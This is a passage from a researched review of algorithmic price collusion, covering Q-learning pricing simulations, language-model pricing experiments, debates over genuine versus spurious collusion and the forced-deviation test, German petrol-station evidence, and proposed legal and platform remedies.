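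The 2020 paper also leaves open who would choose the settings. One firm might benefit from making its program experiment more than its rival's. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Conjeaud lets each firm choose how much its program experiments and proves that both firms earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium. In Conjeaud's simulations, firms tend to choose too much experimentation, which reduces their joint profit but leaves it above the competitive level. The proof concerns programs without memory, so the high profits can't come from punishing a rival for its last price, as they seem to in the 2020 paper.

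### When firms can't see what rivals do

In the 2020 simulation, each program sees its rival's last price. This is realistic for Amazon, where sellers can look up one another's prices automatically, but less so for some financial or electricity markets. In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two firms choose quantities and see only the resulting market price. Demand varied randomly, so a low price could mean that the rival had produced too much or that demand was weak.

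The programs still reached a gain of 76%, compared with 84% when demand was steady and each firm could see the other's output. Some of that difference comes from random demand. After allowing for this, the team estimated that not seeing the rival's output lowered the gain by about 9 percentage points. This effect roughly doubled when demand varied more.

A program with a memory of one period can't track how long a punishment has lasted. These programs instead produce more the lower the last price was. After a price cut, they punish by raising output sharply. The price then recovers a little, so they produce less in the next period, and this continues until output is back to normal. Weak demand sets off the same price war as cheating, because the programs can't tell the two apart.

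The team saw the exercise partly as a test of a possible regulation that would give firms less information about their rivals. The results suggest that this would reduce collusion but not prevent it. In the abstract of the published version (2021), the team added the condition that the programs must have enough time to finish learning.

### Markets with different algorithms

In the main experiments, every firm used the same kind of program with the same settings, which Calvano and colleagues warned might make coordination easier. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed four language models in the four-firm version of Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Lee told each one to maximise its firm's long-run profit and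 showed it the last 20 rounds, but didn't mention coordination or reveal the demand formula. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds.

| Models in the market | Average profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 14 of 20 |
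| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The figure for GPT is negative because its firms charged too much, not because they competed. Their average price was 2.62, so far above the monopoly price that they lost too many customers. Mixed markets had an average gain of 31% and uniform ones 40%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Only the market with all four models was clearly less profitable than the uniform markets. Mixing algorithms therefore doesn't reliably prevent high prices. The results for particular pairs are uncertain because there were so few runs, and other prompts or larger models might behave differently.

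Speed was much less of an obstacle here, as most markets that settled did so within about 30 rounds. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that firms can also gain a profit advantage by using language models in markets with older, standard learning algorithms.

It is less clear that the high prices in Lee's markets are collusion in the sense of the 2020 paper. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini firms lowered their prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude firms only 18%. In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek's firms had a gain of 87% to Gemini's 59%. Unlike Calvano's team, Lee didn't force price cuts on settled markets, but DeepSeek's higher gain suggests that undercutting was often profitable.

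## Whether the algorithms punish price cuts, and what the law should test

Within two months of publishing their simulations, Calvano and his three regular co-authors based a legal proposal on the forced-deviation test. They wrote it for the journal *Science* with Joseph Harrington, an economist at the Wharton School. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) proposes that competition authorities test how pricing algorithms respond when a rival undercuts them.

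Their argument starts with how people collude. Managers first talk and agree on a rule, such as charging a high price and starting a price war if anyone undercuts it. They then adopt the rule, and prices rise. For example, the heads of the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's made their plans in a limousine at Kennedy airport, and the FBI secretly taped producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, in a Hawaiian hotel room.

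Courts rely on evidence of these conversations because the high price and the rule are both hard to prove. To show that a price is too high, a court would have to know the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand that outsiders can't measure precisely. The rule exists only in the managers' heads, and if it works, nobody undercuts and there is no price war to observe. If prices do fall sharply, lower costs or weak demand may be the reason.

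Learning algorithms find their pricing rules by trial and error, so they can collude without a manager inviting a competitor to do so. In 2020 the law required something like a "meeting of minds", so Calvano and colleagues concluded that algorithmic collusion wouldn't be illegal even if an authority discovered it. But an authority can run a firm's software in a controlled setting, change a rival's price and watch the response, which it can't do with a manager's thoughts. The team therefore wanted authorities investigating algorithms to look for rules that punish price cuts, instead of looking for communication.

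The authors identified collusion by a price war, even though competition should produce low prices. They argued that the war is a threat, which firms carry out only if someone cuts the price, and that prices then return to their old level.

Courts couldn't yet use the test, so the team proposed three research steps. Economists and computer scientists would first let algorithms collude in realistic simulated markets, then examine the algorithms' pricing rules for common features. Besides retaliation, the team suggested looking for price matching and for a stronger response to price cuts than to price rises, which is typical of human collusion. The last step was to constrain the algorithms so that they don't learn such rules, much as computer scientists try to prevent racial or gender bias.

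The article describes two legal approaches. The authorities could make certain pricing algorithms unlawful, perhaps under Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. Securities law offers a precedent in the 2017 case *U.S. v. Michael Coscia*, which made some programmed trading rules illegal. Alternatively, the law could hold firms responsible for whatever rules their algorithms learn, which would give firms a reason to keep checking those rules. Calvano and colleagues expected obstacles to both approaches. Algorithms are hard to interpret, courts may be unwilling or unable to handle such technical evidence, and a poorly designed rule could lose the benefits of software that responds quickly to the market.

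### High prices by mistake

An algorithm may also charge a high price because it hasn't learned that undercutting would be more profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this spurious collusion. In genuine collusion, the threat of punishment keeps prices high.

They were responding partly to John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, who had simulated firms that sold identical products and couldn't remember past prices. Firms without memory can't punish a price cut, so prices should fall to about cost. Q-learning programs that updated one estimate at a time still settled on prices well above cost. When Asker and his co-authors let the programs also calculate what other prices would have earned, prices soon fell to the competitive level.

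In a first reply, *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) blamed the way these programs explored. The programs used optimistic initialization, which means they began with very high estimates of what every price would earn. Each price they tried earned less than estimated, so they moved on to another, without any random experiments. The team reran the comparison in a market where a unit costs 1 and buyers pay at most 2. Programs with optimistic initialization again settled on prices well above cost, while programs that experimented at random almost always chose 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

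The team also tested programs with a one-period memory. When the programs experimented at random, those that gave little weight to future profit priced competitively, and those that gave it a lot of weight earned more than 80% of monopoly profit. With optimistic initialization, prices were high even when the programs gave almost no weight to future profit, so a threat of later punishment couldn't be the reason. This contrast is good evidence that the main 2020 result doesn't come from the mistake Asker and his co-authors found. But it casts doubt on one of the 2020 paper's robustness checks, which used optimistic initialization without random experiments and reported almost perfect collusion.

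Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, showed mathematically how such mistakes can last. Suppose two programs without memory each choose between a high price and a low one. While both charge the high price, their estimates of its profit rise. An occasional random cut earns even more, so eventually one program switches to the low price and the other soon follows. Both then earn little, and their estimates for the low price fall quickly because they use it nearly all the time. They rarely try the high price, so its estimate still reflects the period when both charged it. Soon the high price has the better estimate again, and both return to it.

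Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It needs no threat, and it disappears if the programs update all their estimates at the same speed. Calvano and his co-authors point out that it also disappears with more random exploration or neutral starting estimates, as in their own simulations. They expected more advanced methods to avoid the problem too, and cited an early version of Frick's work as an example of fast, genuine collusion. Frick's 2026 results support this less well, because most forced price cuts were slightly profitable.

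### What a forced price cut can show

Calvano's team used the forced-deviation test to separate genuine from spurious collusion, but the test may not be able to do this. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) showed that, in a market with only two possible prices, non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern after a forced price cut, in which the rival lowers its price and then both prices recover.

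Epivent and Lambin found that forcing a program to raise its price set off a price war, just as forcing a cut does. Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that this can still be genuine collusion, because some textbook strategies also punish any departure from the agreed price. They admitted it was puzzling that programs could learn this by trial and error. Their reply also fits poorly with the *Science* article, which had suggested that a stronger response to cuts than to rises was a sign of collusion.

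The rule each program learned may also not work against other rivals. In the 2020 paper, programs matched with new partners kept updating their tables, and profits largely recovered. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn used a similar market with 20 prices but froze the tables before matching the programs with new partners. Prices fell to about the competitive level and stayed there. The programs had overfitted, as each had learned to coordinate with one particular partner.

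Eschenbaum and his co-authors found that, at least in some markets, high prices could persist when programs were paired with new rivals, if each program's only input was its own last price. They call this robust collusion. But a program without its rival's price as an input can't punish a price cut, so Calvano's team would presumably call the collusion spurious.

### The 2026 replication

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) brought these objections together in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 market, froze their tables and ran a series of tests on the same pairs.

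The results matched the original pattern. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. After the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average. In 98% of pairs, both prices returned to normal, usually within about five periods. But the rival also cut its price, by about 0.27, when the researchers forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level.

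Once two programs' tables are frozen, the last pair of prices determines the next. From any of the 225 possible price pairs, prices must therefore end up constant or in a repeating cycle. In 914 pairs of programs (89%), every starting point led to the same outcome. Prices in such a pair will return to normal after any disturbance, so their return after a cut isn't evidence of a response to cheating. Calvano's team had found much the same, and took it to mean that the programs reliably restart cooperation. Training does have some effect, since prices set by pairs of random tables returned to normal only 70% of the time and took about 14 periods to do so.

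The programs also did badly with unfamiliar opponents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a scripted opponent that charges a high price until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it. When the researchers matched trained programs with programs trained in other pairs, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price.

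The punishment reading depends more on whether undercutting is profitable. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 at first and then lost 0.208 in the price war. But a firm that knew its rival's table could choose every price with the rival's reaction in mind, instead of cutting once and returning to its own old table. It might cut, then charge whatever brings the rival's price back up soonest, and then cut again. The researchers calculated that the best plan against each frozen partner would raise long-run profit by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

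This seems to contradict the 2020 paper, in which imperfect replies reduced the programs' profit by only 0.2% on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation tested only whether a program could gain by changing one price, starting from the usual prices, and then returning to its own table. The original method fits this reading because it solved a system of linear equations, while finding the best full plan is a nonlinear problem.

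In game theory, checking single changes is enough if none of them is profitable in any situation, including those that arise only after a price cut. The programs fail this stricter test. The 2020 paper reported an average loss of just under 2% across all 225 states. Losses of that size can add up to a large total because, with a discount factor of 0.95, a gain in every period is worth 20 times as much as a single gain.

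Some of the 17.5% comes from differences in training. The replication stopped after two million periods and regularly reset the market, while the 2020 programs trained until their tables stopped changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs by the original stopping rule, and the best plan still gained 10.4%, though that figure is uncertain with so few pairs. The calculation also assumes that a firm knows its rival's whole table and that the rival never adapts, so a real firm would probably gain less.

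The programs do charge high prices, and a price war does make a one-period cut unprofitable. But the evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that prices stay high because neither program could do better. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the programs never try the more profitable plans, because their random experiments have ended by then. In the terms of the 2023 paper, the two researchers consider the collusion genuine with respect to a one-period cut and spurious with respect to the best plan.

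This weakens the test proposed in *Science*, although customers pay the same high price either way. A forced price cut alone can't establish that punishment keeps prices high. An authority would also need every firm's software, in the version the firm was using at the time. When programs that had not been trained together were paired, the effect of a forced cut could not be distinguished from normal price movements, so testing one firm's program against a stand-in could miss the coordination.

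### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, which circulated in 2020 and appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. Calvano's team wrote *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) with them and three other economists. It reports the results of the study's 2020 version.

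Pricing software became widely available to German stations in about 2017, but no public data show which of them bought it. The researchers inferred adoption from how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how fast it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly within eight weeks. About 30% of stations had shifts in more than one measure, mostly in mid-2017. Many went from five price changes a day to ten.

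Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead if, for example, better managers were more likely to buy the software. The researchers therefore relied on decisions by the brands' head offices, which support and sometimes subsidise new technology at their stations. Those decisions weren't public either, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that appeared to have adopted the software as a proxy.

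| Stations compared | Effect of adoption on margin per litre |
|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.7 cents (about 9%) |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | No significant change |
| Adopters with competitors | +0.8 cents |
| Two-station markets where one adopts | No change |
| Two-station markets where both adopt | +2.2 cents (about 28%) |

The results suggest that the software raised margins by weakening competition. If it had raised them by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The *Science* article cited a 20–30% increase in margins from this study, which fits markets where both stations adopted the software but is far above the average.

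Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the algorithms, which is what we might expect if the algorithms needed time to learn to collude. But nobody outside the companies knows exactly how the algorithms work, and neighbouring stations may have bought the same product. Calvano and his co-authors acknowledged in 2023 that studies like this one usually can't identify why prices rose.

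### Shared software and independent learning

Whether two stations use the same supplier of pricing software matters legally, because a supplier that sets prices for several competitors can coordinate them or pass information between them. Some suppliers advertise that their software avoids price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) distinguish algorithms that help people collude from algorithms that learn to collude by themselves. They thought the first kind raised no new legal issue. In a case involving poster sellers on Amazon, for example, people had communicated and then used algorithms to help them collude.

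Algorithms that learn independently may leave no such evidence. In March 2021, Assad, Calvano and their co-authors wrote that collusion of this kind was legal in many countries. They advised regulators to move cautiously, since a ban on pricing algorithms could do more harm than good and would be nearly impossible to enforce. They suggested a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use, to show whether competitors shared a supplier. They also raised the possibility of giving regulators access to algorithms and their training data.

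Den Boer and his co-authors see less reason to worry about independent learning. The final version of *Artificial Collusion* came out in *Management Science* in June 2026, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026). They argue in the paper that Q-learning reaches collusive strategies far too slowly to be useful to a firm. The firms also have to start the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and list of prices, even though the first alternative the researchers tried performed better. They suspect that such close coordination would require an explicit agreement, and advise authorities to concentrate on software that carries out a cartel's agreement or was designed to collude.

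That argument is strong for Q-learning but may not hold for newer systems. The language models in Lee's experiments, for example, often settled on high prices much faster, though perhaps without punishing price cuts.

Online marketplaces have a remedy that doesn't require proof of punishment. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, whose work the 2021 paper also covers, simulated a platform that shows shoppers only the cheapest products. This had mixed results when the algorithms valued future profit highly, because prices sometimes stayed high and shoppers had fewer products to choose from. A second version also gave a seller that cut its price an advantage in later periods, so that shoppers still saw its product even if rivals undercut it slightly. Prices then fell substantially, and consumers gained under a wide range of conditions. The sellers' total revenue fell too, so a platform that takes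 a percentage of sales might not adopt the rule unless lower prices attracted enough new customers.
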